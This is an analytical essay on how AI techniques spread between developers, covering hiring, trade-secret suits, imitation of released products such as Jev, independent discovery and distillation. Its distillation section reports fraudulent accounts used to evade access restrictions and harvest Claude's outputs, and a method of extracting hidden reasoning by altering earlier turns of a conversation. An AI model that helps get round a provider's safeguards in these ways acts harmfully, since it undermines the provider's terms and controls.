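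Apple has so far made more progress against OpenAI than xAI did, although its case is about consumer hardware. It sued OpenAI, an affiliate and two former Apple employees in July 2026. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters in *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that California law allowed OpenAI to hire hundreds of Apple's staff, but that it would be a problem if they had brought confidential documents that OpenAI was using. OpenAI said in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets.

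In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple a preliminary injunction, and OpenAI offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported on 28 October that the judge had also ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices. OpenAI alleged that one of its own former employees had taken files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Apple's suit may give outsiders their best view of how OpenAI recruits from other companies, but it won't reveal much about how language-model techniques spread.

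### What happened after the big moves

Anthropic is the clearest case of people leaving one leading developer and using their expertise to build another. Its founders, who started the company in early 2021, were former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. That December, Anthropic published research on a language model with 52 billion weights. Meta, a far larger company, did not release OPT-175B, its replica of GPT-3, until May 2022. The GPT-3 paper was already public, so the founders' advantage was probably their experience of carrying out such a project, along with investors willing to pay for the chips. There is no public evidence that they took files.

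Meta tried to hire people with similar experience in 2025, reportedly offering leading researchers packages worth between $200 million and $500 million, according to Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) in *AI Spillover is Different*. Several of its recruits came from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory. In October Meta cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign that hiring stars does not by itself make a company more capable. The cuts are weak evidence for this, because they came only a few months after the recruits arrived and spared the new group that many of them had joined. By late 2026, though, the strongest models still came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so even very large pay offers had not given Meta a quick lead.

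Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that teams do most important science, so companies overvalue individual stars. Their evidence comes largely from studies of how often scientists cite papers by large and small teams, and it doesn't establish how much one person matters in a company. But it fits Amodei's view that teams hold much of the know-how collectively.

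Google lost several of its most senior AI researchers on 5 August 2026. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had co-led the technical work on Gemini, left to found Discovery Loop with Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the founders had come up with the idea only weeks earlier and had no staff or office. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had spent 13 years at DeepMind, took over the laboratory. Google released Gemini 4 models before the end of October, but much of the work on them must have preceded the departures, so later models will be a better test of what Google lost. It is also too early to judge what Discovery Loop has gained.

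Researchers have also moved from American companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Gemini, left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Tencent named Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist that December. Such people could bring ideas and experience, but both companies already had large research groups, and no public evidence shows what the new arrivals themselves added. DeepSeek's rise owed less to recruits from abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

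### Studies of job moves

Economists have studied this channel in other industries for decades. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used monthly survey data to estimate that about 2% of college-educated men in the American computer industry changed employers in an average month. The rate in Silicon Valley was about 40% higher. Computer workers elsewhere in California also moved unusually often, which suggests that state law plays some part. The study did not measure what knowledge these workers took with them.

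Patent citations can be used to measure how much a company uses a recruit's earlier ideas, because inventors must cite the inventions they build on. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal (2011) counted how often companies cited a recruit's earlier patents before and after hiring her, and compared the change with citations to similar patents whose inventors had not joined the company. On average, hiring an inventor more than tripled the company's use of her earlier inventions, an increase of about 219%. But almost half the increase came from the recruit citing her own work, and her share of the citations remained large for years. Much of what a company gains may therefore stay with the recruit, and the company may lose some of it if she leaves.

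Wang and colleagues are among the few to have studied AI workers specifically. They used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace workers' moves among over 16,000 American companies, and estimated how a company's output depended on its own resources and on the AI investments of the firms it hired from. A company was more productive when its AI recruits came from firms that had invested heavily in AI. Allowing for the number of workers, this benefit was two to three times as large as the equivalent for ordinary information technology (IT). For comparison, they cite Tambe and Hitt (2014), who estimated that companies hiring experienced IT workers gained the equivalent of 20–30% of the return that the workers' previous employers had earned on their IT investments.

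Hiring from firms with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments raised productivity considerably, while hiring from other firms had little effect. Wang and colleagues think that people in the flatter, more experimental firms learn a wider range of skills. The leading AI developers probably resemble those firms, but most of the 16,000 companies use AI without building large models, so the results are not an estimate of what Anthropic gains by hiring an engineer from DeepMind.

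### Does the talent follow the success?

A company may recruit well because it is already doing well. Researchers want the best colleagues, the most chips and shares that are likely to rise. Anthropic hired a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the latest year of Zeki's data, when it was already overtaking Google. Some of its later progress would have happened without these recruits. A struggling company can also start hiring and buying chips at the same time, and an outsider who sees only the hiring will give the recruits too much credit for any improvement.

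Wang and colleagues tried to address this by using differences in hiring that a company's own success could not have caused, such as those due to how strictly each state enforces non-competes. Their main results held. But the method works only if enforcement affects productivity through hiring alone. This is doubtful, since non-competes can also change how much companies invest in research and training. Singh and Agrawal's before-and-after comparison also reduces the problem, but a company that had already decided to enter a new field might have hired the inventor for that reason, and might have started citing her patents even if it had not hired her.

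A study of refugees gives stronger evidence because the scientists did not choose when to leave. After the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists in 1933, many German chemists moved to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. It rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new researchers entered them rather than because existing inventors became more productive. So people who move can cause progress where they arrive, although a company hiring a few engineers is a much smaller change than a country gaining whole fields of chemistry.

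There are too few leading AI developers for statistics to settle whether a particular hire caused a particular advance. The order of events sometimes helps. Anthropic's founders joined before the company had any success to attract them, so their expertise very likely contributed to its rise. Meta's recruitment shows that hiring is not enough to catch up quickly, and DeepSeek's mostly home-grown staff suggest that hiring from the leaders is not always necessary. A convincing case that a hire caused an advance would need to show that the company had made little progress on a technique, hired someone who knew it well, and then improved in that area faster than its other work would explain. Outsiders rarely have enough information to show this.

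### Talk between friends and former colleagues

People who change employers usually keep their friends. Dean recruited Vinyals to Google in 2013 after a short email exchange, and 13 years later persuaded him to leave for Discovery Loop. Friends can also share a short idea, or warn each other that something doesn't work, without anybody changing jobs.

Eric von Hippel (1987), in *Cooperation between Rivals*, documented this kind of exchange among engineers at competing American steel mills. An engineer with a problem would ask a counterpart at another company for help and was expected to return the favour. Von Hippel argued that the trade made sense when the information was useful to the person asking but gave its owner little competitive advantage. By that logic, AI engineers would freely share fixes for common software problems but not a technique that halved training costs. But an engineer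 may misjudge what is valuable, particularly when the secret is a failed experiment she no longer cares about.

The evidence from AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that people "gabber at parties in SF". He is well informed but hardly neutral, since he was arguing for much stricter security and OpenAI had dismissed him over an alleged leak, which he disputes. The experts at RAND's workshop considered casual talk a serious risk, but nobody has published a measurement of how often AI secrets leak this way. Measuring it would be difficult because the people who know most have signed confidentiality agreements.

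An engineer who reveals a secret to a friend at a rival company has probably broken her contract. Under Judge Lin's reading of federal law, the friend's employer has not misappropriated the secret merely because he heard it. The employer could become liable if it used the secret and knew, or should have known, that she was breaking her duty of confidence. But if the friend just suggests a promising experiment at work, his managers may not know where the idea came from.

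## Copying from released products

Rivals can also learn from a released product without talking to anyone who worked on it. The release shows them that what the product does is possible. They can get clues about how it works from its price, speed and behaviour, and they can train their own models on its outputs.

### Proof that something is possible

A developer deciding whether to fund a project has to guess how likely it is to work. Suppose a new kind of model would cost $10 million to attempt and would be worth $30 million to the company if it worked. If managers think it has a 20% chance, the expected result is 0.2 × $30 million − $10 million, a loss of $4 million, and they will probably spend the money on something else. After a competitor starts selling such a model, they might raise the chance to 60%, even though they still don't know how to build it, and the expected result becomes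 a gain of $8 million. The effect is usually weaker than this because a competitor that arrives first also takes some of the customers. Cottier's guess that GPT-3's success brought Google's and DeepMind's work forward by about six months is one of the few attempts to measure this effect.

A recent example is Jev, which the San Francisco company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. A customer sends Jev a document and some questions, and it returns probabilities rather than text, such as the chance that an email is spam. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, credited the model to a new architecture, a parallel sampler and a training method named Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The company published no paper and no weights.

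Imitations of Jev appeared within a week. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes many attempts to recreate it from open-weight models, including Kev, which came in three sizes based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. *Jev引爆决策AI模型新赛道，爆红后被卷入原创争议* (Sina, 2026) reports that by mid-October Microsoft, OpenAI and the start-up Fastino had launched their own "decision models", and Cloudflare and Perplexity had released theirs with open weights.

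Jev was unusually easy to imitate because researchers had long known how to turn a language model into a classifier. They mostly learned from the launch that people wanted a general classifier. Some of the larger companies may also have started before September, since a release within a month could be either a quick copy or a project that was already nearly finished.

### Clues from price and speed

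TypeSafe charged $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and quoted response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Output from ordinary language models costs about five times as much as input, partly because the models have to produce it one token at a time. Free output and quick answers suggested that Jev doesn't generate output one token at a time, and Almeida's post confirmed this. Price is weaker evidence than speed because a company can sell at a loss, and Almeida conceded that he couldn't prove Jev's price wasn't subsidised.

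Hume (2026) tried to work out the rest in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*. Hume sent Jev 10,000 queries, tested how response times changed with input length, tested the effect of reordering the questions, and searched TypeSafe's documentation and earlier research. From this, Hume inferred a rough design in which a transformer reads the document once, handles each question in a separate branch, and converts its internal state directly into probabilities.

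Reading the document once for all the questions would save a lot of computation. If the document has S tokens and there are Q questions of q tokens each, answering them separately means processing Q(S + q) tokens, while sharing the document means processing S + Qq. For a 10,000-token report and 50 questions of 40 tokens each, the totals are 502,000 and 12,000 tokens. Outsiders can't see either total, but they can check whether answering 50 questions takes much longer than answering one.

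Hume also suspected that Jev uses mixture-of-experts layers, but called this the least certain part of an entirely speculative account. Other people's tests fit Hume's general account. *Laya, Jev and the Return of the Discriminative Model* (Maier, 2026) summarises a study in which Jev's typical response time stayed at around 270 milliseconds whether it had two options to choose from or 255, as one would expect if it scores all the options together. The same study found that Jev's stated confidence matched its accuracy less closely than any other tested model's did, which is useful for a competitor to know. None of these tests could reveal TypeSafe's training data or how its training method worked.

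The length of a reasoning model's output is another clue. Companies that hide a model's chain of thought generally still charge for it by the token, so customers can see from the bill how much the model wrote before answering. System cards sometimes give more direct clues. OpenAI disclosed in its o1 system card that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in a chain of thought. This gave rivals the general approach, though not the details needed to reproduce it.

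### OpenMythos

In April 2026 a programmer, Kye Gomez, released OpenMythos, code that implements a guess at the architecture of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose design the company had not disclosed. Gomez proposed that Mythos is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token. The code allows up to 16 passes, according to Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026). Most of the other parts came from published research, including mixture-of-experts layers, a memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek had described, and a recent method for keeping the loops stable.

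Outsiders would find the project hard to falsify, although Tech Newsday called it a falsifiable hypothesis. Anyone can run the code and confirm that the design works, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic's model uses it. Timing might help in principle, because a model that makes extra passes on difficult tokens should slow down on those tokens. But response speed also varies when a server groups many users' requests or has a small model draft text for a larger one.

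A public guess can influence research even if it is wrong. Developers who believe that Mythos is a looped transformer have a reason to try looped transformers, and some will probably get useful results whatever Anthropic built. OpenMythos is poor evidence that anything leaked, since Gomez could assemble it from publicly available papers.

### How distillation works

In distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one in training the student.

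A developer starts by assembling prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. It throws away answers that are wrong, garbled or repetitive, using software to check them where it can. Then it trains the student to predict each remaining answer one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

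−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. This is essentially the calculation used in pretraining, so the developer needs no special software. A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the other possible tokens, which carry more information. Outside customers usually see only the text.

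Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents to see how developers there use the technique (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). One example is a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described generating material in languages other than Chinese with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, refining and scoring it, and training smaller Qwen models on the results. A former Alibaba engineer said the technique appeals to teams short of chips because they can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times.

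### What the student learns

Style and format transfer well because they appear in every answer. A few thousand examples can be enough to teach a student model to lay out a proof or call a software tool correctly. Worked solutions also transfer well, especially if they include the intermediate steps, because the student then trains on the steps as well as the conclusion. But a student can pick up the teacher's confident tone faster than its knowledge, so it may look stronger in casual use than it is.

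The student's developer doesn't learn how its rival made the teacher. The teacher's answers don't reveal the rival's data mix, failed experiments or methods for keeping thousands of chips busy, so the developer may have to distil again when a better teacher comes out. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. AsiaOne adds that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips.

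Surpassing the teacher is harder, because the student has no good answers to copy where the teacher fails. It is still possible when the teacher fails often but not always. If a teacher solves a problem 30% of the time, a developer that asks ten times has about a 97% chance of getting at least one correct solution (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A student trained only on the correct solutions may become more reliable than its teacher on similar problems. The developer can also train the student further with its own reinforcement learning and eventually overtake the teacher, but this takes much of the skill and computing power that distillation had let it do without.

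### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but did not publish it. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs.

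In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to the summary *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's exchanges, which targeted Claude's reasoning, numbered just over 150,000, about 1% of the total.

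Sixteen million exchanges would make a small pretraining dataset. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about half a percent of the larger Olmo 3 model's pretraining data. But a developer needs far fewer to teach a model particular skills, since the Shanghai team used 10,750 examples.

Anthropic took these figures from its own records, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to the three companies. Also, not every exchange is a training example. A developer that regularly compares its models with Claude could easily generate 150,000 exchanges through testing, and because Anthropic restricts access from China, even a team that only wanted to test Claude would have had to disguise itself. Testing is a much less plausible explanation for 13 million exchanges.

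The Chinese researchers' papers are better evidence that the practice exists, because the people who did it described it, but they don't show how much it contributed to the best Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and neither has published an estimate that others could check.

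A delay at Z.AI, another Chinese developer, gives some evidence of how important distillation is. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on computing power could push the release into 2027. If this account is right, the safeguards delayed Z.AI by weeks or a couple of months, which suggests a modest dependence on distillation. However, the source is anonymous, and a company that has missed a deadline may want to blame somebody else. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights.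 Z.AI says a new design lets this model match others with 2 to 3 trillion.

### What governments have done

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the collecting could be theft of intellectual property. The regulators replied that distillation is a standard technique. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, they were willing to act against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

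They had not followed this with sanctions by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put developers of Chinese open models on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to listed organisations. In November the Commerce Department instead restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. That makes it harder to train a student model but does not stop anyone from collecting a teacher model's answers.

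### Why it is usually a breach of terms

Anthropic used the word "attacks", but it named violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) also reported the matter as a breach of terms. The accusation could be true without anyone breaking into a server or copying the weights, because the accounts sent prompts and Claude answered them as it would have answered any other customer's.

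AI companies use distillation themselves, so it is awkward to call the technique itself theft. Anthropic describes it as a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their models. The companies object to customers using it to build rival models, though OpenAI's terms allow some exceptions and Anthropic can give permission.

A contract is a weak defence against a company in another country. It also binds only the people who accept it. If a customer posts a million answers online and another company trains a model on them, the developer may have no agreement with that company. If a company uses false names, the developer must also prove who was behind the accounts.

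### Making outputs harder to copy

Developers can hide a model's chain of thought or show only a summary, so that another model trained on its answers gets few of the steps behind them. They can also check customers' identities, limit how much each account can ask, and look for unusual patterns of use across many accounts. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which had been one way to extract Claude's reasoning, and strengthened the separation between its older and newer models.

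These measures also burden honest customers. Hiding a model's chain of thought makes it harder for them to find out where a strange answer went wrong, and identity checks can be a nuisance for a small business. A company can't hide the final answers, because they are what it sells, so it can only make them harder to collect in bulk.

### Who had the idea for Jev?

The best-known copy of Jev apparently involved no distillation. On 18 September 2026, four days after the date of TypeSafe's launch post, the Indian developer Nandakishor Mukkunnoth released Laya, an open model that takes the same kinds of question and returns the same kinds of answer. Maier notes that Mukkunnoth had no access to Jev through TypeSafe's interface, so he evidently worked from public descriptions. Laya's English version has 421 million weights. On one test of sorting news articles, it scored 95% to Jev's 91%, with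 Jev's score taken from other people's measurements. On a test with more than 70 categories, it scored 42.5% to Jev's 87%.

TypeSafe had not explained its training method, but the words "calibrated decisions" were a strong hint to anyone who knew some statistics. Laya's training relies on proper scoring rules, which give a model the highest score, on average, when it reports its true probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that gives probability q to the correct answer scores log q. If a statement is true 70% of the time, a model that reports 70% scores an average of 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3, or −0.61 with natural logarithms. A model that reports 95% averages −0.93. Proper scoring rules go back to papers from the early 1950s, and TypeSafe may or may not use them.

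In *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models with RL a Year Ago*, Mukkunnoth (2026) also complains that TypeSafe presented the "exact same" concept as a breakthrough after he had published it, with weights and data, in March 2025. The press turned this into a claim of copying. The headline of Ferreira (2026), in *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market*, reports that a researcher claims TypeSafe copied their research. It is not known whether anyone at TypeSafe had read Mukkunnoth's paper.

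Nandakishor M's *SalesRLAgent* (March 2025) describes a model that follows a sales conversation and repeatedly estimates the chance that the customer will buy. Like Jev, it uses reinforcement learning and returns a probability without writing any text. But it answers one question, fixed during training, whereas Jev accepts new questions and new sets of answers with every request. Mukkunnoth acknowledges that Jev is more general.

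TypeSafe says it worked in secret for two years. If so, it started before Mukkunnoth's paper appeared, though it may not yet have decided to build something like Jev. If its engineers read the paper, learning from it was lawful, and the complaint would be about credit. They may well not have needed it, because classifiers that return probabilities are much older than either system, and a team that knew the public literature could have reached the same design on its own.

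## Independent discovery of the same idea

Two developers can reach the same technique without learning anything from each other. Sociologists call this multiple discovery and have collected examples for more than a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had apparently made independently. It includes calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and sunspots, which four observers reported in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas thought an invention became very likely once its parts existed. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

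The sociologist Robert Merton had collected about 260 cases of independent discovery by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily. He proposed that all scientific discoveries "are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Both conditions often hold for the leading AI developers, since they read the same papers and compete on the same tests.

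### Are they really the same discovery?

Many of the listed discoveries match only when described loosely. Ogburn and Thomas credited both Kant (1755) and Laplace (1796) with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, but admitted that Laplace's account was more detailed. They considered such unequal contributions the most serious difficulty in making the list. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, but their designs were not all the same. Likewise, two AI companies may share the general idea of using reinforcement learning while their training recipes have little in common.

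A list of matches also can't show how often matches occur. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews attempts to measure this. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implied that someone else made the same discovery first in about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, more than one team independently made the same discovery for 2.9% of the proteins studied between 1999 and 2017. Patent disputes suggest a far lower rate for inventions, about 0.02% of successful applications.

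These figures don't refute Merton, because researchers usually stop working on a problem once they learn that somebody has solved it. Periods when news travelled badly are a better test. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides increasingly worked on different topics instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed methods that remained largely unknown in the United States for decades. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important, and uncommon for other ideas.

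### How long until somebody else finds it?

A simple model shows how quickly a second discovery can follow the first. Suppose that everything needed for an idea is public, that N developers are looking for it, and that each finds it at a constant rate of r per month. After the first discovery, N − 1 developers are still looking, so the average wait for the second is

1/((N − 1)r)

and the chance that it happens within t months is 1 − e^(−(N − 1)rt). With six developers that would each take a year on average (r = 1/12), the average wait is 2.4 months. The chance of a second discovery within three months is about 71%, with no copying at all.

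Each further discovery takes longer because fewer developers are left to make it. On average, the third discovery comes 5.4 months after the first, and the sixth comes more than two years after the first. The chance that all five rivals follow within three months is about one in 1,900. One quick follower is therefore weak evidence of copying, but five would suggest that they had learned something from the leader or had all started from the same recent event.

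The result depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured for AI developers. In the example, the five remaining developers together find the idea at a rate of five times a year, so the average wait is 2.4 months. If they found it at the roughly 2.5% a year that Clancy's academic figures suggest, the average wait would be 40 years. The wait is probably much closer to 2.4 months for an idea that every leading company is looking for, but an odd idea that nobody else takes seriously could stay exclusive for a long time.

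The constant rate is also unrealistic because it implies that a team that has worked on a problem for 11 months is no closer to solving it than one that started yesterday. Outsiders also see release dates, which may be months after the discoveries. A company that has nearly finished a model may release it early because a rival has launched one. This makes the gap between the discoveries look shorter, even though the company learned nothing about the rival's method.

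### When developers follow the same fashions

In the model, each developer's chance of success is independent of the others'. In practice, developers often take up a subject at the same time, after an exciting paper or when faster chips make an old idea practical. Suppose that all six developers pursue half of the promising ideas, at a rate of 1/6 per month each, and that nobody pursues the other half. The average rate is still 1/12, but any idea that one developer has found must be one that all six were pursuing. The average wait for the second discovery is then 1.2 months, and the chance of one within three months rises to 92%.

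Shared research fashions leave half the ideas undiscovered. *What makes a scientific fact ripe for discovery* points out that researchers who aren't independent will probably succeed or fail together. If the developers specialise and only two of the six pursue a particular idea, the second discovery comes a year after the first on average, and the chance that it comes within three months is 22%. To judge whether a short gap is suspicious, one therefore needs to know who was already working on the problem.

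*Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, considers problems that stayed open for decades until two researchers solved them at nearly the same time. The post's author could understand this if one researcher had heard only that the other had solved the problem, but knew of no such contact. A colleague, Ken Regan, suggested that random events tend to bunch, as buses do. In AI, everybody can learn from a product launch that a problem has been solved.

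### What innovations cost to develop

How many others could discover an idea depends partly on what the experiments cost. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, he added up the compute used in its experiments. The costs below assume Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, at the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier.

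| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the original paper | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Process all the tokens of a text at once | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $60 |
| Rotary position embedding (2021) | Represent the order of tokens | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $130 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Compute attention with less memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $900 |
| Grouped-query attention (2023) | Share keys and values among queries | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $2,700 |
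| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | Use many small experts | 1.2 × 10²³ | $165,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Learn to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | $535,000 |

Multi-token prediction used the most compute of any innovation in the catalogue. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and so didn't need a full training run to test. Barnett found that about half the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s.

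Academic groups produced seven of the 36, and only five of the 17 used in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. Many universities and small companies could evidently have afforded the experiments. When many groups are searching, a second discovery can come quickly even if each group is slow. In the waiting-time model, 50 groups that would each need ten years on average produce a second discovery about 2.4 months after the first, the same as six groups that would each need one year.

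Some innovations required far more hardware. One method of splitting a training run across many chips used little compute in total, but its developers tested it on a cluster as powerful as about 480 H100s. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projected a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 if the trend continued. On the same assumptions, that would cost about $1.4 million, which the leading developers could easily afford but most university groups could not.

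These figures leave out failed attempts that never reached a paper, and the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a much larger model. A student might find a good idea for $900 without being able to tell whether it is worth using in a run that costs $100 million. The catalogue also excludes reinforcement learning and whatever the closed companies have kept private. It therefore supports the view that many groups could have had these ideas, but it is weaker evidence of how many could have recognised their value.

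### Two proofs from one AI model

Researchers can now also arrive at the same idea through AI models, since two people who ask the same model the same question may get the same answer without ever having spoken. This happened in July 2026, when two papers solving the same problem in quantum cryptography reached a public archive three hours apart. *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* (Hall, 2026) reports that one was by Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two campuses of the University of California. Both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the main ideas.

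The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which hides a message in a quantum state so that a thief can't split it into two parts that both reveal the message once the key is known. For a message of one bit, two thieves can always succeed half the time by agreeing on a guess. Researchers wanted an efficient scheme that kept them very close to one half without extra assumptions. In the new scheme, the key is a random choice from 4ⁿ − 1 standard measurements on n quantum bits, and the message determines which result that measurement will give. The thieves' chance of both succeeding is at most

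½ + ½√(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1))

which for 20 quantum bits is about 50.05%.

*Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) calls Ananth and Sahai's construction and proof "essentially identical" to Ragavan's. The only substantive difference was in the proof of one intermediate result. But the researchers had used the model differently. Ragavan had it work in two-hour stretches, pushed it towards a simpler kind of argument, and got a complete solution in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai used software built at UCLA that helps AI models propose and criticise solutions.

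The researchers had more in common than the model. Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question at the same institute in Berkeley earlier that month, and the model was newly released, so they were unlikely to have started at very different times. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". The scheme was also a small change to one already published by other researchers. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), which merged their work, mentions a third group that was independently studying a wider family of schemes that includes theirs. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from the literature rather than the model.

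Engineers at rival AI companies could get matching suggestions in the same way. In the waiting-time model, a capable new AI model raises r for everyone at once, which shortens the gaps between discoveries. The effect may be weaker in AI development than in mathematics because a suggested change to a language model still has to be tested, and one company might test it immediately while another ignores it. Companies that rely on their own private models may also get different suggestions.

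### Telling copying from coincidence

Similarity is useful evidence of copying only if it would be unlikely without copying. Shared arbitrary choices are stronger evidence than shared good ideas. If ten values of a setting work equally well, two developers choosing at random will agree one time in ten, and will agree on three such settings one time in 1,000. The unusual radar position in the *WeRide* case was this kind of evidence. But two companies may have taken a setting from the same paper, and engineers often prefer certain numbers, such as powers of two. If a rival's model had 256 experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does, that would be weak evidence of copying.

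Shared errors are often better evidence of copying, since engineers have no good reason to reproduce a bug. But they aren't conclusive, because scientists have sometimes made the same error independently, as Merton noted, and two companies may have used the same faulty public code. AI models make both shared bugs and shared odd settings weaker evidence, because two engineers who ask the same model for code may receive the same ones. The cryptographers also made matching choices. Both papers used the full set of measurements, although Ananth and colleagues show that a much smaller set would have been enough.

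If a company hired someone who had worked on the technique at a rival, the hiring date can help show whether the company discovered it independently. But people change jobs so often that such a hire will precede many releases by chance. Fallick and colleagues estimated that 2% of workers in the American computer industry change jobs each month, and at that rate a team of 100 loses about six people in three months.

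The best evidence of independence is work that began before the rival disclosed anything. American patent law depended on such evidence until 2013, because it generally favoured the first person to make an invention over the first to apply, and the patent office held proceedings to decide who that was. The cryptographers have a partial record of this kind. Ragavan sent his proof to a friend, Yao-Ting Lin, who was also one of Ananth's students. Lin couldn't read it immediately because he was in a meeting with Ananth, where he heard about the other proof.

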